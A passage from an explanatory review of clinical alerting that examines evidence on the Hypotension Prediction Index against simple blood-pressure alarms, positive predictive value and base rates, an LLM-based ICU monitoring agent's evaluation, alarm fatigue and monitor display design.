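| 74 | Falls below 65 | Correct alert | Yes |
| 82 | Falls below 65 | Missed event | Yes |
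| 70 | Rises to 80 | False alert | No |
| 71 | Stays near 71 | False alert | No |
| 73 | Rises to 85 | False alert | No |
| 80 | Stays above 75 | Correct silence | Yes |
| 88 | Stays above 75 | Correct silence | Yes |
| 92 | Stays above 75 | Correct silence | Yes |

Over all ten readings, the rule has a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 50% and a PPV of 50%. Without the three readings that the selection removes, sensitivity is still 75%, but specificity and PPV both rise to 100%. They rise only because the selection removes every false alert, not because the rule has improved.

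Most HPI studies report accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen reading before hypotension as riskier than a randomly chosen reading without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, a lower MAP counts as riskier. Ranking all ten readings by MAP puts 15 of the 24 pairs in the correct order, an AUC of 0.63. For the seven readings left after selection, it puts 11 of 12 pairs in the correct order, an AUC of 0.92.

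Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a larger simulation of the same kind, in which selection raised the AUC of the MAP from 0.75 to 0.93. The same effect occurs with real patients. Wijeysundera and colleagues cite a study by Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues that predicted hypotension by extending the line between two successive MAP readings. A similar restriction raised the method's AUC from 0.69 to 0.88.

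A graph in the original HPI paper had made Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspicious. At one alarm limit, the index had a specificity of about 100% and still detected more than 60% of hypotensive events. That would mean practically no false alerts during surgery, when a surgeon can press on a large vein or cut an artery at any moment.

The selection may have harmed the index as well as the test of it. In the training data, a MAP below 75 mmHg was a perfect sign of hypotension, so using any other feature in that range could only make the prediction worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the model therefore learned to rely on MAP and neglect the finer details of the waveform that it was built to use. They could not prove this because the features are secret. Their simulation covered only MAP, as Wijeysundera and colleagues point out.

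They found the same selection, or the same suspicious curve, in six of eight later validation studies. The position paper *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) also discusses an erratum that withdrew the main conclusion of a published HPI validation study. It calls for the algorithm to be validated again or completely redeveloped.

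### The same patients, with a pressure alarm

If the index mostly follows the MAP, a plain MAP alarm should do about as well. The original paper did not test this. It compared the index with the change in MAP over a few minutes, which is a weak comparator because a fall from 100 to 90 mmHg means something quite different from a fall from 80 to 70 mmHg.

Davies, Vistisen and colleagues (2020), in *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index*, did compare the index with the MAP itself. In 255 patients having major surgery, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.926, against 0.807 for the MAP. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen, the latter a co-author of the study, noticed that only the curve for the index had the suspicious shape. That is hard to explain if both predictors were tested on the same examples, and the description of the methods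 was too brief to settle whether they were.

Later comparisons had different results. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, followed 100 patients through moderate- to high-risk surgery and recorded the index alongside the usual monitoring. An alarm at a MAP of 73 mmHg agreed with the HPI alarm 97% of the time, so the two would differ for about five minutes in a three-hour operation. That agreement is partly inflated because it includes all the time when neither alarm was on, but the two also performed similarly at predicting hypotension. For hypotension within five minutes, the AUC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for the MAP. The PPV was 31.9% for the HPI alarm and 32.9% for a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg.

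That PPV also shows how easily the score can be misread. Only about a third of the alarms were followed by hypotension, although an HPI of 85 looks like an 85% chance of it. The developers had selected examples with and without hypotension separately, so the proportion with hypotension did not match that in an ordinary operation.

The largest comparison of the index with mean arterial pressure (MAP) is *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), which pooled nine earlier studies with 2,022 patients. Five of its fourteen authors work for Edwards, which makes the index. The paper repeated the original analysis, which starts from the hypotension and looks back, and added one that goes through the readings in order and looks ahead, as a clinician has to. For predictions five minutes ahead, the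 index had an AUC of 0.957 in the backward analysis and 0.923 in the forward analysis. The index therefore predicts hypotension accurately with either method, as the paper concluded, but MAP alone reached 0.932 in the forward analysis.

AUCs are a poor guide to what an alarm is like to work with. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) measured how much warning an alert gives, how often it is right and how many events it misses, all of which a clinician would notice. They used recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam, who had 448 hypotensive events in total. The clinicians had not seen the index, so it could not have influenced their treatment.

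The HPI monitor has two kinds of alert. An alarm sounds as soon as the score reaches 85, and if the score stays there for 40 seconds, a window pops up that suggests treatment. Rellum and colleagues compared both with MAP alarms set at six limits, three of which are in the table.

| Alert | Mean warning (minutes) | PPV | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI pop-up (85 or more for 40 seconds) | 2.6 | 56% | 1.1% |
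| HPI sound (85 or more) | 2.4 | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70 | 1.8 | 32% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.2 | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 | 3.5 | 20% | 3.0% |

The sound alert hardly differs from a MAP alarm at 72. The pop-up is clearly better, with a PPV about twice as high, but it also has a 40-second delay that the MAP alarms lacked. When Rellum and colleagues added the same delay to the MAP alarm at 72, its PPV rose to 50%, it missed 0.5% of events, and it gave as much warning as the pop-up. Nearly all of the pop-up's advantage therefore came from the delay, which filters out brief dips, and very little came from the analysis of the waveform.

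This study counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until the hypotension began. This strict rule partly explains why the warnings were much shorter than the 5 to 15 minutes in the original validation. The researchers also had no record of treatments, so they inferred them from sudden rises in blood pressure. Both choices applied to all the alerts, so they affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between alerts. Most patient monitors cannot yet delay a MAP alarm by 40 seconds, and Rellum and colleagues want such an alarm tested in practice before anyone treats it as equivalent to the index.

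A high HPI adds little independent evidence when the MAP is already a concern, though an anaesthesiologist who sees a MAP of 71 and an HPI of 88 may take the second number as confirmation. Both numbers come from the same arterial pressure wave, so a badly placed pressure sensor could make both wrong together.

### Following the trend did not help

One might expect the direction of the pressure to predict hypotension better than its current level. Rellum and colleagues tested a simple version, which extends the latest change in a straight line:

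$$\text{predicted MAP} = 2 \times \text{MAP}_{\text{latest}} - \text{MAP}_{\text{earlier}}$$

If the MAP was 76 a minute ago and is 70 now, the formula predicts 64 in another minute and gives an alert. If the MAP then rises from 70 to 71, the prediction becomes 72 and the alert disappears, although the patient is hardly safer. Pressure often fluctuates like this as it falls. With one-minute steps, the method missed more than half of the hypotensive events, and with five-minute steps it missed 96%.

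Mulder and colleagues also found that extrapolation did slightly worse than the current MAP, with an AUC of 0.85, and that the change in MAP alone did much worse, with an AUC of 0.66. For hypotension within the next few minutes, how close the pressure already is to 65 mmHg matters more than which way it last moved. Trends can still be useful. Mukkamala and colleagues cite one study in which adding recent averages and variability to the current MAP raised the AUC by about 10%, and a line through two readings is a far cruder measure of trend than a cumulative sum.

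### The case for the index

In their 2024 paper, Davies and colleagues answer the criticism by defending the gap between 65 and 75 mmHg as a "grey zone", where a patient is neither clearly hypotensive nor clearly safe. Published thresholds for kidney and heart injury are spread across this range, and other medical tests, such as the blood test for heart failure, have a similar zone. Mukkamala and colleagues agree that the grey zone makes sense, because a MAP slightly above 65 mmHg can still be too low for some patients.

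This is a good reason to leave out patients who end up at a MAP of 70, but not those who are at 70 now and at 80 later, because their outcome is clear. Enevoldsen and Vistisen had already suggested applying the grey zone only to outcomes and allowing any MAP beforehand.

Davies and colleagues also deny that the index simply repeats the MAP. They write that neither the MAP nor the systolic or diastolic pressure is a feature by itself, since all 23 features are combinations. But a combination of features can reproduce the MAP without including it by name. At a MAP of 75, the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98, so the two can disagree. These are the extremes among more than four million readings, however, and they do not show how often the index and the MAP disagree or which is then right.

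Published figures for how closely the index tracks the MAP differ. In Davies and colleagues' data, the MAP accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, report a rank correlation of 0.99 in Mulder's 100 patients. A rank correlation measures only how consistently the index rises as the MAP falls, so a curved relationship does not lower it, which may explain part of the difference.

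They also object that the MAP has an unfair advantage because any vital sign predicts its own future. Heart rate predicts a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUC of 0.97, and a pressure falling to 65 has to pass through 70. This is true, but it is why the MAP should be the comparison. Anaesthesiologists already get this much warning of a low MAP from the monitor, so a new index has to add to it.

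They also warn that an alarm set at 72 mmHg would lead to overtreatment. In their data, only 18% of readings of exactly 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. But an alarm set at 72 also sounds at 70, 68 and 66, where the risk is higher, so 18% is not that alarm's PPV. Mulder and colleagues measured the PPV directly and found that it was no lower than the HPI alarm's.

The best evidence for added value in the 2024 paper is a reclassification analysis, which counts how many predictions become right or wrong when the index replaces MAP. The improvement was 7.6% when both kinds of error counted equally, and 45% with a ten-to-one weighting towards getting non-events right. This could be a real advantage for a department mainly worried about false alerts. However, its size depends heavily on the weighting, and Rellum and colleagues' results suggest that a short delay would also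 remove many false alerts.

Some defenders think that the argument about accuracy misses the point. Longrois and de Tymowski (2023), in *The hypotension prediction index is clinically relevant*, contrast a physiological approach with what their subtitle calls "a purely computational debate". One practical argument of this kind is that the monitor that calculates the index also estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat and the resistance of the vessels, and suggests a cause for the coming hypotension. A low pressure with normal blood flow suggests widened vessels, which call for a different drug than a weak heart does. An alarm that prompts the anaesthesiologist to check this screen early may lead to a better choice of treatment.

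That is a good argument for the monitor but a weaker one for the index, because a MAP alarm could also prompt the anaesthesiologist to check the same screen. Michard and colleagues, who are critical of the HPI, add that the index has nearly doubled the price of the pressure sensors.

### Which simple rule, and which patients?

An anaesthesiologist can't inspect a secret algorithm, but can ask how it compares with something simple. Asking this about the HPI revealed more than seeing the formula probably would have. Mukkamala and colleagues recall an earlier example, a 2009 competition to predict low blood pressure in intensive care, in which the winning methods simply used the latest MAP. These methods caught about 80% of events with a specificity of about 80%, but their PPV was low.

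The simple rule used for comparison should be one that a sensible clinician could set up on the existing monitor. For a low MAP, that is an alarm a few points above the danger level. For a climbing heart rate, it might be a tighter upper limit or an alarm at 20 beats above the patient's starting value. A comparison with a rule that nobody would use, such as the bare change in MAP, proves little. Edwards Lifesciences' brochure *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* describes the index as having "superior predictive ability" over commonly measured variables, based on one two-centre study. A buyer should ask what those variables were and whether later studies have confirmed the result.

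A comparison should also test both alerts on the same readings, with the same definition of an event and the same delay. The result also depends on the MAP alarm's limit. Averaged over all events, including missed ones, the HPI pop-up gives about 35 seconds more warning than a MAP alarm set at 70. Compared with a MAP alarm set at 75, it gives less warning but is right far more often, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an advantage at either limit. It is fairer to choose the limit at which both alerts miss the same small number of events, and then compare their false alerts and warning times.

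Trials that compare HPI-guided treatment with usual care do not establish whether HPI detects anything a MAP alarm would miss, since an earlier MAP alarm might have reduced hypotension just as much. Michard and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that studies comparing HPI with earlier MAP alarms were under way.

An algorithm can do well in one group of patients and poorly in another. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* tested the HPI in 282 patients who were breathing without a ventilator, most of them in intensive care. It found an AUC of 0.94 and, at the limit of 85, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79%. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports only moderate to low accuracy in 20 patients receiving part of a liver from a living donor. Twenty patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the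 result is plausible because the surgeon clamps and releases large vessels during a liver transplant, and the pressure can collapse within seconds without any earlier sign in the wave.

The right threshold for a simple MAP alarm also depends on the patient. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a method that calculates the risk of hypotension at each MAP from a patient's age, sex and general health. Older and sicker patients, men, and people having emergency surgery need an alarm at a higher pressure. If an algorithm outperforms a 72 mmHg alarm in frail 80-year-olds, that may be because 72 mmHg was too low for them.

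## How often are alerts right, and how do errors change clinicians' responses?

Researchers can test a hypotension alarm against a clear event, such as a MAP that stays below 65 mmHg for a minute. A trend alert signals that a vital sign has changed course, which is harder to define, and even a real change may need no action. The reported share of correct trend alerts therefore depends heavily on what the researchers counted as correct.

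### What counts as a correct alert

In the iAssist test (also described in Brouse, Dumont and colleagues, *iAssist*, 2007), the software detected 868 changes, about 23 per operation. Clinicians considered more than half significant and fewer than 7% artefacts. The remaining four in ten or so, about nine per operation, were presumably real but unimportant. For instance, when the anaesthesiologist turns up the anaesthetic gas, the blood pressure falls as intended and the software reports the fall. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) cannot distinguish this fall from one caused by bleeding, because its only input is the pressure.

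The PPV of iAssist is either a little over 50% or more than 93%, depending on how these alerts are counted. The higher figure is the right one for judging whether the detection method works, but an anaesthesiologist who has to look up 23 times per operation will care more about the lower one. Neither figure measures sensitivity, because the clinicians rated only changes that the software had found.

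The low share of artefacts is encouraging, given how much electrical equipment is in an operating room. iAssist can also use Brouse's detector for electrocautery noise in the ECG. In 38.5 hours of recordings from 15 operations, the detector mistook clean signal for noise at a rate of 0.71% and missed real noise at a rate of 0.33%. It is apparently easier to train software to ignore electrocautery than to identify which real changes matter.

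Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff would be expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a deterioration, according to Klopfenstein in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms meet this definition. To label large numbers of alarms quickly, Klopfenstein's method searches the patient's record for changes in medication or breathing support around the time of each alarm.

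This method is practical, but it treats the staff's response as the correct answer. If an alarm makes a doctor check the patient and rightly decide to wait, the method will probably label it non-actionable. It will do the same with an alarm that everyone wrongly ignored. In a unit where staff ignore many alarms, the records will make those alarms look less important than they were.

Researchers can ask experts instead, but experts disagree, especially about slow changes, as Tjepkema found with ward patients. Agreeing on a rule first makes their judgements more consistent. In *Detecting Patient Deterioration Early Using Continuous Heart rate and Respiratory rate Measurements*, two intensive care physicians reviewed recordings from hospitalised COVID-19 patients. Their general rule was that a change of around 20% in heart rate or breathing rate over at least 20 minutes called for action. By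 that rule, the patient whose heart rate climbs from 80 to 110 in twenty minutes, a 38% rise, clearly counts as an event. A climb from 80 to 92 would not. Bleeding could cause either, so experts who apply the rule consistently can still be wrong.

It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a reading was genuine. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues, 2020), two trained assistants watched operations live and marked artefacts in the arterial pressure. A third person later marked artefacts in the recordings of the same operations. *What is new in hemodynamic monitoring and management?* reports that, across 88 operations, the later review found only 32% of the artefacts marked live. Someone in the room can see a colleague flush the arterial line or lean on the tubing, whereas the recording shows only a change in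 pressure. Studies that test alerts on stored recordings have therefore probably counted some artefacts as real events and credited the software with detecting them.

### Why most alerts can be false when the software is good

Suppose researchers have settled on a definition, and the software performs well by it, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It monitors 1,000 five-minute periods, or about 83 hours of anaesthesia, and 20 of these periods contain an important change.

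| | Important change | No important change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, a PPV of 27%. The software is wrong in just 5% of the uneventful periods, but there are 49 times as many of those as eventful ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of periods with an important change,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

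Perfect sensitivity would add two true alerts and raise the PPV only to 29%. A specificity of 99% would cut the false alerts from 49 to about 10 and raise the PPV to about 65%. When important changes are rare, designers who want clinicians to believe the alerts should improve specificity first.

The PPV also depends on how often important changes occur in the patients being monitored. In operations with heavy blood loss, perhaps 100 of the 1,000 periods contain an important change. The original software would give 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, a PPV of 67%. In minor procedures with 5 such periods per 1,000, its PPV would be 8%. Two colleagues who use the same software for different kinds of surgery could therefore form opposite opinions of it that are each correct for their own patients.

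A specificity figure also means little without the length of the period it applies to. If the software made a new decision every minute, with a 5% chance of a false alert each time, the same 83 hours would produce about 245 false alerts instead of 49. The real number would be lower, because consecutive decisions use much of the same data and tend to be wrong together.

Of the 933 periods without an alert, 931 had no important change, so the negative predictive value, the share of silent periods that are truly uneventful, is 99.8%. But software that never gave an alert would reach 98%. *Attitude of resident doctors towards intensive care units' alarm settings* cites a study of intensive care alarms with a PPV of 27% and a negative predictive value of 99%. Almost any system can achieve a negative predictive value that high when events are rare, so it is not a good reason to rely on silence.

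Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, faced the same difficulty with circEWS, an intensive care early warning system that predicts circulatory failure within the next eight hours. They define circulatory failure as raised blood lactate, which can mean that tissues lack oxygen, together with either a MAP of 65 mmHg or less or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. Only 3.1% of the time points in their data fell in the eight hours before such a failure.

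The full model had an AUC of 0.94, an apparently modest improvement on the 0.88 of a simple model that used only the latest MAP, lactate and drug dose. Hyland and colleagues also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the PPV at every level of sensitivity. It was 0.47 for the full model and 0.25 for the simple one. When events are rare, this measure is more informative about false alerts than the AUC.

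Hyland and colleagues then tested a smaller version of circEWS on data from another hospital, where only 1.8% of time points preceded a failure. An alert with the sensitivity and specificity in the worked example would have a PPV of 37% at the first hospital's rate and 25% at the second's. To compare the models fairly, the researchers adjusted the second hospital's results to the first one's rate. That makes sense for judging the algorithm, but the alerts clinicians received at the second hospital would have the unadjusted PPV.

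### The price of an earlier warning

Most detectors can be set to alert sooner, but this usually lowers specificity. In Rellum and colleagues' comparison, raising the MAP alarm from 70 to 75 mmHg nearly doubled the warning time but lowered the PPV from 32% to 20%. Ten minutes before becoming hypotensive, a patient looks much like many others who will not, and the two groups become easier to tell apart as the event approaches.

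The same happens with a CUSUM. In the earlier worked example, the alert came at a heart rate of 88. With a limit of 5 instead of 15, it would come two readings sooner, at 86, but it would also come for a patient whose heart rate rose to 84 and 86 and then returned to 80.

A long prediction window can inflate PPV. circEWS predicted 90% of circulatory failures, 82% of them more than two hours ahead. An alarm counted as correct if a failure followed within eight hours. That window suits an intensive care unit where doctors work eight-hour shifts, but most operations are over sooner. If only alarms in the last half hour before a failure had counted as correct, the same alarms would have had a much lower PPV.

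Repetition is another source of unwanted alerts. circEWS calculates a new score every five minutes, so a patient who stayed at high risk could set off twelve alarms an hour. Hyland and colleagues therefore silence it for 30 minutes after each alarm. They estimate that a doctor who responded to every alarm would check each patient only once every two shifts. However, a new problem may arise during the silence. circEWS allows for one such case by ending the silence early if the patient goes into circulatory failure and recovers.

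Better information can reduce both missed events and false alarms. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, argue that highly sensitive alarms always produce many false ones, and that further progress requires a different approach. Their algorithm compares data from several sensors, much as a clinician checks an ECG heart rate of 150 against the arterial pressure wave.

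Manufacturers have so far mostly accepted false alarms, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they set specificity low on purpose. This is understandable, since people may blame the monitor for a missed emergency but rarely for another needless alarm, even though clinicians have to deal with it.

### Two current evaluations

ICUGuardian, which researchers in China described in 2026, takes a very different approach from a CUSUM. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to reassess an intensive care patient every hour. It keeps a record of the patient's course and of its own earlier alerts, so that it can hold back repeats. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, tested it on records from 100 past intensive care stays. At each simulated hour, the software had access only to what was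 on record by then. (This Yang is not the one whose methods iAssist uses.)

One task was to anticipate the start of a major treatment, such as drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation or a transfusion. ICUGuardian issued 271 alerts and anticipated 48 of 61 such starts (79%). But 195 of the alerts (72%) had no matching treatment start that was countable in the evaluation. If all of those are treated as wrong, at most 28% of the alerts were right.

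Some of the other 195 alerts may also have been right. In 128 of them, the patient never received the treatment during the recorded stay, but in 83 of those 128 a relevant measurement was abnormal at the time of the alert. A patient with a low MAP who received no drug for it may not have needed one, or the staff may have reacted too late or not at all. It is impossible to tell which from the records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an abnormal measurement does not prove that treatment was needed.

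They also asked three intensive care physicians to review 46 alerts. For each alert, the physicians rated the alert time and the time staff actually started the treatment, without knowing which was which. The physicians found the alert time acceptable in 114 of 138 ratings (83%), even though the alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment. They preferred the alert time in 30% of comparisons and the actual start in 20%. They accepted both in 30% and chose neither in 21%.

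The blinding makes this a fairer test than asking doctors whether they like an alert. The review shows that when a treatment was coming, the physicians usually considered an earlier warning reasonable. The 83% is not a PPV, because the review included only alerts for patients who received the treatment, which excluded the 128 alerts that were not followed by treatment. The physicians' average rating fell below acceptable for alerts more than 12 hours before treatment.

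Yang and colleagues selected stays with more events than usual, so the base-rate calculation implies a lower PPV among ordinary patients. An hourly assessment would also be too slow for the operating room, where the patient with the climbing heart rate could lose a lot of blood between assessments.

Their comparison with conventional alarms shows how much repeats add to the number of alerts. For deterioration involving several measurements, such as kidney injury, a simple threshold rule detected 85% of events but gave 45 alerts for each one it detected. Silencing repeats for 12 hours cut this to 5.9, but the rule then detected only 70%. ICUGuardian detected 71% with 2.6 alerts per detected event, a PPV of about 38%, compared with 2% for the threshold rule without silencing. Holding back repeats can also cause missed events, as it did for one of the 13 treatment starts that ICUGuardian missed.

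EDDI (Early Detection of Diagnostic Information) is closer to the anaesthesiologist's daily work. It runs on a laptop connected to the ordinary anaesthesia monitor and reports when trends leave their normal range. It is meant to detect low blood volume, a fall in the heart's output, and the body's stress response, usually to a painful stimulus. *Assessing the accuracy of an expert monitoring system* (2025), an entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, describes a planned evaluation in 200 patients having routine surgery in New Zealand. Recruitment is planned from January 2026 to January 2027, and the entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results.

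The anaesthetist will record an assessment of the patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers will compare it with EDDI's alerts. One of their measures is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction is important when events are rare. Suppose the clinician's assessments define the important changes in the 1,000-period table. Software and clinician then agree in 949 periods (95%), but chance alone would produce agreement in about 916, because both nearly always report no important change. Kappa is therefore only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's other measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, would be 0.48.

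The study tests whether EDDI is better than, worse than or as accurate as a clinician, but its design can hardly show that EDDI is better. If EDDI detects blood loss ten minutes before the anaesthetist does, the comparison may count the early alert as false. The registry also lists no blinding, so an anaesthetist who has seen an alert may be more inclined to agree with it. An independent reference, such as experts who review each case without seeing either judgement, would help with both problems, though the experts would have to work from recordings.

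### What false alarms and misses do to behaviour

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that the two kinds of error have different effects. After many false alarms, a clinician has less reason to act on the next alarm, so compliance falls. After misses, silence is less reassuring, so reliance falls and the clinician looks at the screen more often. Low compliance can delay treatment, whereas low reliance mainly takes up attention. If this simple account is right, designers might be able to manage each kind of error separately.

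Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with an automated warning aid. For some, the aid tended to give false alarms, and for others it tended to miss faults. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

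A likely reason is that false alarms are conspicuous. Someone who has just seen the software report a fault that wasn't there may doubt that it can monitor the system at all, and so also trust it less when it reports no fault. The difference may be even larger in anaesthesia, because clinicians notice false alerts more easily than missed changes. But the students used the warning aid only briefly in a laboratory, and no patient depended on them. The experiment is better evidence that false alarms can damage trust in both alerts and their absence than of how much they would in an operating room.

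People seem to comply less with alarms when they expect fewer of them to be true. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they expected half to be true, they responded to about half. The other 10% responded to almost all alarms or almost none. Compliance depends on the PPV that people perceive, which may differ from the real one.

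Matching the response rate to the PPV is a poor strategy when all alerts look alike. With the software in the worked example, a clinician who responded to a random 27% of alerts would catch about 5 of the 18 real changes and miss 13. Responding to every alert would mean 67 checks in 83 hours, less than one an hour. That is little work if each check is a glance at the heart rate graph. If missing a real change is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary check, any alert with a PPV above 2% is worth checking.

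Ignoring an alert can still be reasonable when checking it would be unusually risky or when the clinician has information that the software lacks. An anaesthesiologist who is placing a breathing tube may endanger the patient by looking away, and can sensibly wait half a minute before checking an alert that has a 27% chance of being true. If the surgeon is using electrocautery and the ECG heart rate jumps to 150 while the arterial wave stays regular, the alert is far less likely to be true than the average one. The same goes for an alert about a fall in blood pressure just after a drug given to lower it.

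Clinicians who selectively disregard alerts in this way rely on evidence about each alert. Clinicians with alarm fatigue also fail to act on alerts, so a low response rate alone cannot show whether clinicians are judging alerts well or have stopped paying attention to them. An evaluation would also have to record whether the alerts they ignored were false more often than those they acted on.

### What happens in intensive care units

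Intensive care staff hear far more alarms than any of these calculations assume. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital, with 771 in one unit, or about one every two minutes. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms in 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary care unit. Only 227 came from patient monitors and the rest from infusion pumps, ventilators and other machines, so even a perfect patient monitor would have removed only part of the noise.

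Staff cause many alarms themselves. In an older study by Lawless, which *Detecting False Alarms* also describes, staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days. They classed 68% as false and 26% as the result of their own handling of the patient, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* likewise treats staff-triggered alarms as a separate category of false alarm. These may be easier to dismiss correctly because the nurse moving the patient knows the cause, although a colleague who hears the alarm from the next room does not.

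In a study by Mosch, Sümer and colleagues, *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, an observer followed nurses and physicians through their shifts in a German university hospital for a total of 102 hours. Staff mostly paused alarms at once or ignored them, often with no further reaction, unless the alarm was red, the highest priority. This fits the laboratory finding that people respond less to alarms they expect to be false. The observations do not show that the ignored alarms were false, and the nurses may not have been typical, since the ward manager had suggested which ones to follow.

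The same staff used even alarms that required no action to follow how a patient was doing, which a response rate would not capture. They adapted to the pattern of alarms without being aware of it. One physician explained that deteriorating patients set off alarms all the time, so the problem could be noticed from a distance. The physician feared that with less sensitive limits, "I'd only notice it when it's really bad".

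This complicates the case for removing every non-actionable alarm. That physician used frequent alarms as a crude trend display, so a unit that suppressed them would need to provide the information in another form. The physician also relied on the monitor's silence as a sign that the patient was stable. That inference depended on the alarm limits being suitable, but Mosch and colleagues found that they were sometimes unsuitable by the next shift because nobody had updated the record.

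The alarms already in use can affect how staff respond to a new trend alert. If an intensive care unit had alarms at the rate Tsien recorded, staff would hear about 820 in 83 hours, of which 8%, or about 66, would matter. If the unit then added the software from the worked example and gave its 67 alerts the same sound, about 84 of the roughly 890 alarms and alerts would matter. The sound would have a PPV of about 9%, although the PPV of the new alerts alone was 27%. If staff matched their response rate to the 9%, they would ignore most of the new alerts along with the other alarms.

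The laboratory experiments suggest that people would respond more if fewer alarms were false or non-actionable, but field evidence is still missing. Klopfenstein wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether fewer non-actionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue or improve responses. A validated questionnaire to measure alarm fatigue had only recently become available, and researchers had not yet used it to test any such change.

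## How should a detected change be communicated in the operating room?

If a trend alert sounds like every other alarm, clinicians will probably treat it the same way, so it needs to be distinct. The anaesthesiologist may be placing a line with their back to the monitor when the software detects a change, so they must be able to notice the alert from there and understand it without stopping work.

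### Five things to convey

A complete message includes which vital sign is changing, in which direction, by how much, how fast, and with what certainty. For the patient whose heart rate climbs from 80, the alert at 10:06 could be "heart rate up 9 in 6 minutes, moderate certainty". An ordinary alarm sound conveys little more than priority, so the clinician has to look up for the rest.

A screen can easily show which vital sign changed, the direction, size and speed of the change, and how certain the detection is. In a sound or a vibration, each of these details multiplies the number of signals clinicians have to learn. Four vital signs, two directions and two sizes make 16 signals, and adding two speeds and two levels of certainty would make 64. A designer therefore has to decide what clinicians must know at once and what they can read when they look up at the screen.

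### Why a changed number goes unnoticed

Change blindness is the failure to see a change that is in plain view. A change normally attracts the eye because something moves or flickers. If a person looks away while it happens, they miss that cue and have to compare what they see now with what they remember.

An anaesthesiologist who sees a heart rate of 92, and then 98 four minutes later, has to remember the first number to notice the change. Neither number is remarkable, both appear in the same colour and place, and the anaesthesiologist has read a dozen others in between. Gasciauskaite, Lunkiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future*, put the capacity of working memory at five to nine items, and a monitor easily displays more than that.

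Failures to notice or understand a problem seem to be common in critical incidents. David Tscholl's article for ESAIC cites an analysis of 200 such incidents in anaesthesia and intensive care. The analysis found situation awareness errors in 81.5% of them, mostly in noticing or understanding a problem rather than foreseeing it. The cases came from an incident reporting system, so they may not be typical of all incidents.

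### Making the trend visible

The simplest way to communicate a detected change is to mark it on the screen. Researchers in Vancouver added a visual cue based on trend information to a standard anaesthesia display, and 22 anaesthesiologists used the display with and without the cue in six simulated scenarios. With the cue, they detected changes 14.4 seconds sooner on average and missed 0.23 fewer events per scenario, or about one fewer in every four scenarios. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 26 seconds for the time saved and 0.02 to 0.44 for the reduction in missed events.

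The reduction in missed events probably matters more than the seconds saved. The cumulative sum in the heart rate example takes six minutes to detect the climb, so another 14 seconds would hardly matter. A missed change, however, goes unnoticed until someone looks more carefully or a threshold alarm sounds.

The format of the trend also affects how quickly people see a change. In five screen-based experiments from Auckland, anaesthetists from two hospitals noticed changes in vital signs faster with a graph than with a table of past numbers, though no more accurately. The difference in speed disappeared when both formats contained the same number of data points, so the graph's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of history it can show.

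Adding more variables or making the graph flatter slowed the anaesthetists down. On a graph 30 mm tall with an axis from 0 to 200, the rise in heart rate from 80 to 89 measures only 1.4 mm. An axis from 60 to 120 would make it 4.5 mm but would also enlarge harmless fluctuations.

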